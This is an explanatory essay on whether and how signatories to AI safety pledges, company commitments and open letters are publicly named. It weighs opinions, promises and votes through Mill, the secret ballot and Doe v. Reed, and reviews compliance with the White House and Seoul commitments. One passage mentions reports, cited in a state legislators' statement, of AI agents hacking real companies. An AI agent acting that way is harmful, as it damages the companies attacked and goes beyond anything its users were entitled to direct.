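# Public naming of signatories to AI safety pledges and open letters

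## What people and companies sign, and the ways a name can be disclosed

Companies, employees, researchers and politicians sign public documents about the safety of artificial intelligence. A signatory is a person or organisation that signs such a document, whether or not the name is published. The organiser collects and checks the signatures and publishes the list. Organisers differ in how much they reveal about signatories. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a UK government press release from an AI summit in Seoul, lists the names of sixteen companies that agreed to a set of safety commitments. Two years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. On 28 July 2026, the day the statement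 came out, akrolsmir saved a copy of the signatory list on the code-sharing site GitHub (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of its 1,134 entries, 267 have "Anonymous" in place of a name, followed by an employer such as Meta.

### Five kinds of document

The Seoul document belongs to the first of the five kinds, the company commitment made to a government. It is a pledge because the signatory promises something about its own future conduct, and breaking the promise usually carries no legal penalty. Most signatories are frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most capable models. In a recent example, executives of six companies and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists its four measures as internal controls on models, an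 internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The wording is soft, in that companies "should" do these things. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that the document has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A code with legal effect is also voluntary to sign, but signing changes the company's position under a law. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. A company that signs the code and keeps to it can use this as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way. The duties the code covers began on 2 August 2025, and the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August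 2026 as the start of enforcement. A company can sign only part of the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only.

Statements by experts are open letters, which are published texts that state a view or make a request and that supporters sign. The signatories promise nothing about their own conduct. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* came out in early 2026. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* reports that the declaration was released as the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing unlimited military use of its technology. The declaration demands, among other things, a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have shown it to be safe. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. According to Dawn, the signatories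 also included a teachers' union, an actors' union, several faith organisations and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The label "experts" is therefore loose, and organisations sign as well as individuals.

Employees who sign an open letter often depend on its recipients for their wages. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported, not to retaliate against staff who go public with risk-related information after other channels have failed. Retaliation means harm done to someone because they signed or spoke, whether by an employer, a government or members of the public. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous.

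Election candidates also sign pledges to voters. ModernAction's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* (26 August 2026) reports that more than 15 candidates across the United States had signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises that includes support for mandatory safety reviews of AI models. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska.

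### How much of a name the public sees

Public naming means publishing who signed, usually with an employer or a job title. It isn't always clear whether an entry counts as "named". On the Pacing the Frontier list, one entry reads "Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist, OpenAI". Another gives only "Jun", of Google, and a third gives "Roon", an online handle, of OpenAI. Jun and Roon are both among the 867 named signatories in the copy that akrolsmir saved, although a stranger would struggle to work out who Jun is.

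Other organisers disclose different details. In late November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, about the effects of the company's push into AI on jobs, democracy and the climate. Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the staff group that hosts the letter, lists 1,039 signatories by job title and the part of the company they work in, without names. By contrast, the sign-up form in the Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* has a field for a display name and makes affiliation optional. Signatories who use an institutional email address can also get a badge confirming that the address is real.

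The public may not even learn signatories' job titles. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits on military use of the company's models. The Decoder repeated that figure from the *New York Times* and told readers nothing else about who had signed. Around the same time, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter called We Will Not Be Divided. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that the letter's organisers verified signatures and let signatories stay anonymous.

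| Degree of disclosure | What the public sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full name with employer | A name and a company, often with a job title | Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist, OpenAI (Pacing the Frontier) |
| Name alone | A name with nothing to show where the person works | A Leiden Declaration entry with the affiliation left blank |
| Pseudonym | A handle or invented name, with or without an employer | "Roon" (Pacing the Frontier) |
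| Job title alone | A role, sometimes with a department | The Amazon letter |
| Verified anonymous signature | No name, plus the organiser's assurance that the person is eligible | Anonymous entries in We Will Not Be Divided |
| Bare count | A number | The Google employees' letter to Jeff Dean |
| Name held back until a condition is met | Nothing, or a running total, until the condition is met, and the names after that | An organiser who promises to publish every name at the 500th signature |

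The rows run very roughly from more disclosure to less, with exceptions. For example, "Director of security" in a department with one such director identifies a person more reliably than a common first name does. A reader also cannot tell from "Anonymous" whether anyone checked the signature, so the entry may stand for a verified engineer or for somebody who filled in a web form. Only the last row describes disclosure that changes over time. Such disclosure often goes with a conditional pledge, which takes effect, and may become public, only if enough others make it too.

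A published list also reveals something about non-signatories, the people and companies that could have signed and whose absence others can notice. In July 2026 several technology companies signed a letter in favour of open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Anthropic was "notably absent" from the signatures. Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter.

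Organisers keep lists open, so a missing name or a total is accurate only for the day it was checked. The UK government added organisations to its page for the Seoul documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signatories in the copy from its first day. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the figure above 1,200, and Willison quotes 1,324.

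### Anonymous to whom

Somebody usually knows who an anonymous signatory is. The name may be hidden from some audiences but known to others. At least five audiences matter: the organiser, the signatory's employer, the other signatories, governments, and the general public.

The organiser tends to know most about a signatory, because checking a signature generally means learning something about the person who made it. This is also true outside AI. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) is a statement about how institutions should judge scientific work. According to its signatories' FAQ, DORA (2020), even an organisation has to supply the first name, last name and job title of the person signing for it. The organisers use these details to validate the signature and check that the person has the authority to sign.

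Companies join the EU code by emailing a form to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission then publicly lists the signatories that agree to be listed. A company could therefore be a signatory known to its regulator but not to its customers and competitors. This kind of anonymity, which is open to companies as well as people, has little in common with that of the 267 unnamed employees on the Pacing list, who presumably worry more about consequences at work than about the regulator.

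An anonymous signatory is generally harder to identify at a larger company. Axios put the workforce of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so an anonymous entry beside "Google" in We Will Not Be Divided leaves a manager with about twenty times as many candidates as one beside "OpenAI", if not more. A manager could narrow either group by considering who has been talking about the Pentagon at work. Details in the entry can narrow it too. Amazon has about 1.53 million employees, but a job title and a department together may leave only a handful of candidates.

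Signatories are also an audience for each other's names. The employee letter We Will Not Be Divided said that the Pentagon was playing Google and OpenAI off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". It was meant to let employees at rival companies see who had signed, whatever the public saw. An organiser could in principle do this by circulating the names among the signatories and showing outsiders only a total.

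The letter to Jeff Dean shows how one document can disclose different information to different audiences. Newspaper readers learned only the number of signatories, while Dean, as the recipient, may have seen every name. It is unclear from The Decoder's report whether he did. Calling the letter "anonymous" would be accurate for newspaper readers but perhaps quite wrong for Dean.

### Signing for oneself and signing for a company

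Most signatures on an employee letter include the employer's name, so readers can easily take them as the employer's view. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in its legal fight with the US government through an amicus brief, a written argument that people who are not parties to a case submit to the court. Fortune (2026) reported that they said they had signed in a personal capacity. People who sign this way speak only for themselves, and the company's name shows who they are and why their opinion might be informed.

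On 28 July 2026, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed Pacing the Frontier, which listed his title and employer. On the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Sixty-two Meta employees were on the list, but their signatures were not an endorsement by Meta.

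Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement officially, but each had to do so separately from its employees' signatures. A newsletter post, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces the text OpenAI published as a company, which includes a hope of contributing to work led by the US government. That text is OpenAI's position, while the 330 signatures from its staff are personal. The signatures also don't all mean quite the same thing. On the full list, 70 people attached public comments, and The Decoder concluded from these that the signatories disagreed on a fair amount beyond what the statement covers.

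An organisation needs a person to sign for it. The EU's rules call for someone "with sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive. Each signature therefore involves two names, the company's and the executive's, and the public may see either or both. The Seoul list names only companies, while the White House document of September 2026 names executives, each signing for a firm.

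It is harder to tell whether a chief executive is signing personally or for the company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, appears on the Pacing list as one of 533 Anthropic employees, and two months later he signed the Joint Commitment on Anthropic's behalf. His name and title are the same in both places. Readers can tell the two capacities apart only from the type of document and whether the company has made its own statement.

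### The questions that follow

Anyone who organises an AI safety pledge or open letter, or is considering signing one, has to decide when signatories' names should be public. The case for publishing names may not be equally strong for an opinion, a promise and a vote, meaning a choice counted under fixed rules whose result binds everyone in the group, including those who lost. What does a government achieve by publishing a list of companies, and how much does a well-known person's name add to a letter? Employees will want to know what could happen to them after signing and what would protect them. They may also wonder whether a public list makes people feel pressure to sign things they do not believe. Organisers need to know how to check that a signatory listed as "Anonymous" at Meta really works there, and whether names can stay sealed until enough people have signed that nobody stands alone.

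## Opinion, promise and vote: why the case for naming differs

Removing names harms opinions, promises and votes to very different degrees. Someone who signs an opinion in an open letter vouches that something is true or ought to happen, but owes nobody any further action. A promise, such as a company commitment or a candidate's pledge, gives other people a claim on what the signatory does next. A vote, once counted under fixed rules, binds even those who lost.

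### What disappears with the name

Most open letters contain little evidence that readers can check. If engineers attached test results proving that AI companies can't yet control their most capable models, readers could check the results without knowing who the engineers were. Without such evidence, readers rely on the signatories having seen something that outsiders haven't, so they want to know whether a signatory works on the models, has a good record of judgement or stands to gain from being believed. A name lets them look this up. An employer and a job title answer some of these questions, which is why a verified "Anonymous" from Meta still carries weight. If readers know nothing about a signatory, they can judge the opinion only by the argument for it.

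A promise is nearly useless without names. If an unnamed company promises that outsiders will test its models, and some company later releases an untested one, nobody can tell whether that company broke its word or never gave it. Names let critics compare what a company does with what it promised. Technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to shield households from the electricity costs of data centres. Four months later Boak (2026), in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*, reported that a critic was contrasting the companies' lobbying with what they had signed.

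Some promises don't need public names. A promise to a regulator can work without them if the regulator knows who made it and is willing to act on a breach. If five hundred anonymous engineers promised to stop work on a certain day, anyone could roughly check that promise by counting absences. The public needs the names when it is supposed to check a promise that each signatory keeps or breaks individually.

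If a vote is counted properly, its result stands whether or not the voters are named. In a November 2025 letter, Senator Markey's office recalled that the US Senate had voted 99–1 that summer against a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would still have failed if the clerk had published only the totals, but people in North Carolina would not have known that their senator Thom Tillis cast the one vote on the other side. Publishing how each person voted also lets anyone check the count. Elections can do without such a list because officials keep a record of who voted, separate from the ballots that show how they voted.

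### The argument for voting in public

So if names add nothing to the result of a vote, the case for publishing them has to rest on something else. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), rested it on answerability. His argument in chapter 10 comes down to four premises:

1. Anyone who votes exercises power over other people, because the result binds them too.
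2. Nobody has a moral right to power over others for their own benefit. They hold it in trust for the people it affects.
3. Someone who holds power in trust must answer to those people for how they use it.
4. People can't call someone to account for a choice they can't see.

Mill argued that voters should vote in public because a vote is a trust. If it were the voter's own property, how they used it would be nobody else's business, and Mill thought the secret ballot taught people this mistaken view. He compared the voter to a juror, who has to decide on the evidence, whatever their personal wishes. The comparison fits his argument for public voting because, although English juries deliberated in private, their verdicts had to be unanimous, so everyone in the courtroom knew how each juror had decided.

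Mill thought that people who have to defend an unpopular vote are more likely to have reasons for it, and he did not expect publicity to make them vote as their neighbours wanted. He also accepted that secrecy was "justifiable in many cases, imperative in some", for example where the powerful could coerce everyone else. His claim about Britain was partly empirical. He wrote that landlords, employers and customers had been the main threat to an honest vote a generation earlier, but that by 1861 the greater danger was the voter's own selfishness.

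The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the case for public voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). They argued that a single vote almost never decides an election, so the voter's interest in the outcome gives them hardly any reason to vote one way rather than another. Defenders of secrecy, by contrast, tend to assume that voters, left alone, will vote for the outcome they want. If a voter would gain £10,000 from a party's victory and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected gain from voting for that party is one penny. Almost any other motive can outweigh that, including spite or a liking for the candidate's face.

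Brennan and Pettit argue that people do care what others think of them. Under open voting, people might have to justify their votes to their neighbours, so they would lean towards choices they could defend with reasons a neighbour could accept. Those reasons are more likely to concern the common good than the voter's own finances. This step in the argument seems weaker than the arithmetic. A neighbour can reward agreement as easily as good reasons, and in a town where nearly everyone supports one party, the easiest vote to defend may be the popular one.

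### Bribery, intimidation and the secret ballot

The traditional reply is that secrecy discourages bribery and intimidation. Under the secret ballot that Australian colonies introduced in 1856, the state prints identical papers, the voter marks one alone in a booth, and the paper goes into a box with everyone else's. Votes are hardly worth buying because the buyer can't find out whether the voter took the money and voted the other way. A landlord who threatens tenants can't check how they voted either.

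Ballot secrecy protects voters only if it is compulsory. If voters could choose to reveal their ballots, an employer could ask to see them and treat a refusal as evidence of how they voted. An anonymous signature on an open letter gives weaker protection because the signatory can usually prove having signed, perhaps with a confirmation email, and someone with enough power can demand that proof.

Chile provides good evidence of how much coercion there can be under open voting. Until 1958 its parties printed their own ballot papers, so landowners could see which one a farm worker took to the polls. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, compared districts before and after the government brought in a single official ballot. Before the reform, districts where more people worked as tenant labourers on large estates gave much more support to right-wing parties, which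 the landowners backed. After the reform this difference disappeared, presumably because landowners could no longer see how their workers voted, rather than because the workers had all changed their political views.

Brennan and Pettit accepted that bribery and intimidation count against open voting, but thought that many contemporary societies could avoid them. That may be right for voters whom no single person can ruin, but it is less obviously right for people who depend heavily on one employer, as the Chilean labourers did. AI researchers are far better paid and can find other work more easily, although those who want to work on the most capable models have only a few companies to choose from.

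Annabelle Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, argued that the case for secrecy doesn't depend on these dangers. In her view, Mill treated citizens and their representatives as though they had the same powers and responsibilities. Citizens have legitimate differences of belief and interest, and a democracy entitles them to act on these without first satisfying their neighbours. She objects to the third premise, that everyone with a share of power owes other people an account of how they use it. Even someone who accepts that premise might think that people with less power owe less of an account, and that someone casting one vote among 150 million owes very little.

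Legislators, by contrast, vote on behalf of others. A US senator casts one vote in a hundred for millions of people, who can hold the senator to account only if they know how the senator voted. The US Constitution therefore lets one fifth of the members present in either chamber require a vote by name. The public record can also reveal disagreements that the totals hide. Shortly before the November 2026 election, Senate Democrats blocked a bill about who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted's Campaign* reports a procedural vote of 57–43, three short of the 60 needed, and names Jon Ossoff, Raphael Warnock, Maggie Hassan and Amy Klobuchar as the four Democrats who sided with the Republicans.

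Bribery is a worry with legislators' votes too, since anyone who pays for a vote can check the record. James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argued in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019) that reforms in the 1970s that put many more congressional votes on record mainly helped lobbyists. But voters who can't see how their representative voted have very little to go on at the next election, and most legislatures have accepted the risk from lobbyists.

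### *Doe v. Reed*: signing a petition

Petition signatures fall somewhere between an opinion and a vote. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state may publish them. In 2009 the legislature of Washington State expanded the rights of registered domestic partners, including same-sex couples. Opponents collected more than 137,000 signatures, above the 120,577 needed to force a referendum on the law. Voters kept the law that November by 53% to 47%. Months before the vote, several groups had requested the petition under the state's public records law, and two of them planned to put the names online in searchable form. The campaign's organiser and some signatories sued to stop the release.

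The challengers argued that publishing the names on any referendum petition violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They also argued, more narrowly, that publishing the names on this petition would expose people to harassment. The Supreme Court ruled only on the broader argument and rejected it by eight votes to one.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, agreed that signing a petition expresses a political view, so the state needed a strong enough interest to justify disclosure. He found one in protecting the integrity of the process. State officials ordinarily checked only 3 to 5% of signatures, and members of the public who could read the list might find forgeries, duplicates and signers whom a collector had misled about the petition. He thought disclosure placed only a modest burden on people who sign typical petitions, which concern matters such as taxes.

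Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result and would have gone further. He reasoned that a Washington voter who signs a referendum petition takes part in making law, and that Americans had mostly voted in public until states began to adopt the secret ballot in 1888. Since the Constitution had allowed public voting for a century, he argued, it could hardly forbid publishing a petition. He added, in the spirit of Mill: "Requiring people to stand up in public for their political acts fosters civic courage".

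Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought that disclosure would deter people from signing and that the state could protect the count with less harm by putting the names in an electronic database for its own officials to search. His proposal resembles the verified anonymous signatures on some AI letters. Roberts would answer that officials miss invalid signatures. That is a fair worry when a state samples one signature in twenty, but a much weaker one when an organiser checks all of a thousand signatures.

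The majority held that signatories can still keep their names private if they show a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would bring threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private parties. The test comes from the Court's earlier cases on political donations, including a 1982 case that excused the Socialist Workers Party in Ohio from naming its donors. The evidence in that case included threatening phone calls, police harassment and the firing of 22 party members within a year, so losing a job for one's politics counts as harm under the test.

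The justices disagreed about how easily a group should qualify. Justice Samuel Alito wanted the exemption to be available quickly and early, since people decide whether to sign before any court has ruled. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought it should be rare. The Washington signatories went back to the trial court with their narrow argument and lost in 2011 because they had too little evidence that anyone had suffered for signing. The state released the petition. The signatories appealed, but the court dismissed the case as moot because the names were already on the internet and no ruling could remove them.

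*Doe v. Reed* concerns what a state may disclose, so it doesn't oblige the private organiser of an open letter to publish or withhold anything. The state's main reason for disclosure also doesn't apply to such a letter. Forged signatures could push a referendum petition past the threshold at which it suspends a law that a legislature has passed, but no law changes however many engineers sign Pacing the Frontier. The exemption test carries over better, because it depends on the likely consequences for a particular group of signatories. An organiser could apply it before launch by checking whether staff at the companies concerned have suffered for speaking up before.

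### Signatures that do two jobs

Some documents mix opinions, promises and votes. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter saying that they might leave, which combined a demand with something close to a conditional promise. Officials may count a signed union card much like a vote. Signatures by chief executives and politicians are harder to classify, because these people can often do the thing they are signing about.

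In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Earlier that month he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI. Musk had signed an opinion about what laboratories should do, so strictly speaking he broke no promise by starting one. Many readers would still feel something had gone wrong, probably because a person who runs a laboratory can carry out part of the request without waiting for anyone else. Whether a signatory could do this seems a good test of how far an opinion implies a promise. An engineer who calls for a pause can't order one. A chief executive who asks governments to build monitoring tools can't build them alone either, so signing such a request implies much less of a promise. A company can remove the remaining doubt by making its own statement, as Anthropic did after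 Dario Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier.

The opposite arrangement, in which an individual signs a promise that belongs to a company, appears in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Reports disagree about who signed it for OpenAI. Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026), describing the document that President Trump posted, names the company's president, Greg Brockman. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names its chief executive, Sam Altman. This hardly matters for the promise, because OpenAI is responsible for the controls and audits whoever signed. In an open letter of personal opinions, the confusion would be serious, because readers would not know whose opinion they were reading.

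Candidates' pledges, such as the AI Pact, which supports mandatory safety reviews, are promises about power that the signatories don't have yet. (The European Commission runs an unrelated AI Pact, under which more than 230 companies have made voluntary pledges and appear on a public list.) A candidate's promise is to voters, who can use it only if they know which candidate made it. Candidates have also accepted public attention by standing for election, so publishing their signatures exposes them to little more.

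Some organisers publish enough for readers to follow a candidate over time. American Promise, which campaigns for a constitutional amendment on election spending, lists each candidate's name, state, party, the office sought and the date of the pledge. The date lets readers separate what a candidate did before the pledge from what they did afterwards. The Polarization Research Lab, which asks future candidates to pledge to run positive campaigns, publishes its signatories so that reporters and the public can follow their careers. Many of these people are students or political staff who may never stand for office, so naming them is more questionable than naming someone already on a ballot.

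In chapter 12 of the same book, Mill argued that voters are entitled to know a candidate's opinions and how the candidate means to act, but should not normally demand binding promises, because a good representative may learn something in office. On this view, a candidate should publish a signed opinion about AI safety laws but refuse to sign a pledge to vote for them. Campaign groups want more than opinions. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported that a group called Guardrails Action had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Mill made an exception for voters whose only choice was someone likely to be under the influence of hostile interests. Voters who think AI companies have bought their candidates might well say they are in this position.

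A promise about how someone will vote can be checked only if the vote is public. In the November 2025 letter, Senator Markey's office asked Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the annual defence bill if it contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Anyone could have compared such a commitment with the roll call. Ordinary voters make similar promises on the website Sway, where members of a group called No Data Centers pledge to vote only for candidates who will stop new data centres. Sway shows 63 voters in the group and has a page of its members. But these people will vote in secret, so no one can find out whether they kept their word. Publishing their names may encourage friends to join, but it can't make the promise enforceable. It also lets a hostile neighbour or employer infer how they probably voted, which the secret ballot exists to prevent.

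Even when a pledge, its signatories and their votes are all public, people can disagree about whether a vote broke the pledge. Americans for Tax Reform, a US campaign group, publishes the names of legislators who promise in writing to oppose any increase in income tax rates, and by 2012 nearly all House Republicans had signed. A set of temporary tax cuts expired at midnight on 31 December 2012, and the next day 85 House Republicans voted for a bill that restored the lower rates for most people but not for the highest earners. Whether they had broken their promise depended on which day's rates one used for comparison, because the bill raised taxes on the rich compared with December but cut taxes for nearly everyone else compared with that morning. Grover Norquist, who ran the group, decided that the legislators had kept their promise.

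The AI Pact could produce such disputes. AP expects Democrats to take over Congress in 2027, so signatories who won their races will soon face recorded votes. The data centre bill of 2026, for example, would only have required state regulators to consider making technology companies cover the costs, and opponents called it a campaign gesture. A senator who had promised to protect households from higher bills could have voted against it and claimed to have kept the promise. Public names make that argument possible, and voters must judge it from the text of the pledge and the senator's reasons.

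### Signatories with power over the matter

Mill's four premises hardly mention ballots. They apply to anyone whose choices bind other people, whether that person is voting, signing a bill or deciding to release an AI model. This suggests considering a signatory's power over the subject of a document as well as the kind of document it is. An open letter signed by an engineer with no say over releases is little more than an opinion. When a legislator or the head of the company signs the same letter, it also gives some indication of how they will use their power.

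In 2026, five state legislators signed a letter calling on frontier AI companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing development, with outside verification. They were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. Wiener's office named all five and pointed out that they had written the first US laws on AI safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), dated 3 September, cites reports of AI agents that had hacked real companies. The letter is a request and binds nobody, but companies that read it will notice that the signatories have already passed one round of legislation and could propose another. If the five had not been named, companies could not have judged how seriously to take the letter, and voters could not have objected.

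Support for someone else's letter works in a similar way. On 4 August 2026 Josh Gottheimer's office announced in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) that the New Jersey congressman backed the employees' statement and wanted mandatory rules for AI. Gottheimer promised no particular vote, but he would owe his constituents an explanation if he later voted against such rules. Governors who sign pledges are in the same position but have more direct power. AP's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026) reports that 23 Republican governors signed the data centre pledge, among them Greg Abbott of Texas, whose election opponent was already campaigning on the issue. If the White House had announced only the number of governors, Texans could not have known whether theirs had signed.

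The case for naming therefore gets stronger as the signatory's power over the matter grows, and the usual reason for secrecy tends to get weaker. A legislator answers mainly to constituents, who are supposed to be able to remove a representative they disagree with. An engineer who signs against an employer's wishes mostly risks punishment from that employer, whose conduct the letter is about. Publishing the engineer's name gives the public a little more reason to believe the letter, but it also lets the company retaliate.

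People in the middle are harder to classify. A company's chief scientist has a good deal of influence over what it trains and releases, but also has a boss. Meta's Shengjia Zhao still signed Pacing the Frontier by name, though someone less secure in the same job might have been willing to sign only anonymously. If organisers refused anonymous signatures from senior staff, some would not sign at all, and the public would never learn that a person with influence over the models was worried about them. If organisers accept such signatures without comment, a senior manager can anonymously call for restraint while publicly approving the next training run.

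An organiser could reduce this problem by publishing the signatory's level of authority but not their name. From a description such as "Anonymous, takes part in release decisions", readers would learn what power the signatory has, but not whether they used it consistently with the letter. At a small company, the description may also identify the person almost as surely as a name. This trade-off may be acceptable for an opinion, but it would not be for a promise about those release decisions, because the people relying on the promise would again have nobody to hold to it.

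## Company commitments: what publishing the list achieves

The main reason to hide an engineer's name is to protect them from being sacked or harassed at home, which hardly applies to an organisation. There is also a positive argument for always naming organisations. A company that signs a safety commitment makes a promise to the public as well as to the government that asked for it. Outsiders can check the promise only if they know who made it, and companies that expect such checks will behave better than they otherwise would. The evidence supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

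The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit are a clear example of a promise to the public. In the text, which the UK government published, the companies undertook to "provide public transparency" about how they carried them out. Representatives of thirteen of the sixteen original signatories also gave statements for the government's press release, in which David Zapolsky of Amazon wrote that companies should be open about how they were "honoring their global commitments". Companies that took public credit for the promise have little reason to object when the public holds them to it.

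### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have people try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights (trained parameters) from theft. Other commitments covered public reporting, watermarks for AI-generated content, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

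*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on 30 yes/no indicators, each a passage quoted from the commitments. A company got a 1 if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the passage described, and a 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

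The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed results give Palantir 100% instead of zero, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences has a reason not to describe them to thieves. A company could likewise have shared information with governments in confidence without earning the point for it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models.

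A zero on public reporting is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others may not have had to report anything, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market or, for later signatories, than the company's own previous best. High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks.

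Some of the promises were too vague for anyone to check, so knowing who signed them is not much help. The signatories agreed to work on "protecting children", for example. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this promise because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show that signing changed what companies did. The automated part of the search covered conduct from the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. First-round signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for second-round signatories. But the first round included most of the leading developers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. The study has no scores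 from before the signing or from similar companies that never signed, and researchers would need one or the other to measure an effect.

Publishing the names made it possible to check whether the companies kept their promises. The White House set up no monitoring of its own, so academics and journalists did this work. Wang and colleagues mention that Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, asked the seven original signatories how they had kept each promise, and that all but Inflection replied.

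### The Seoul commitments and the missing frameworks

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company measures severe risks from its models and what it will do if the risks become too high. Nine of the first sixteen signatories on the UK government's list were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

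The UK government added four signatories in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, but didn't name them in its log of changes. Readers can identify them by comparing the original sixteen with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The four are Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Stelling, Murray and colleagues also counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Ten months after the deadline, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI still had nothing listed on METR's index. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's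 framework dealt with AI that runs on the user's own device.

A published framework may not contain everything the company promised. The Seoul signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks have both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore written both parts of the promise into a framework.

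### The accusation against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google was advertising the model as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the promise didn't apply. About a week later, it published a six-page card.

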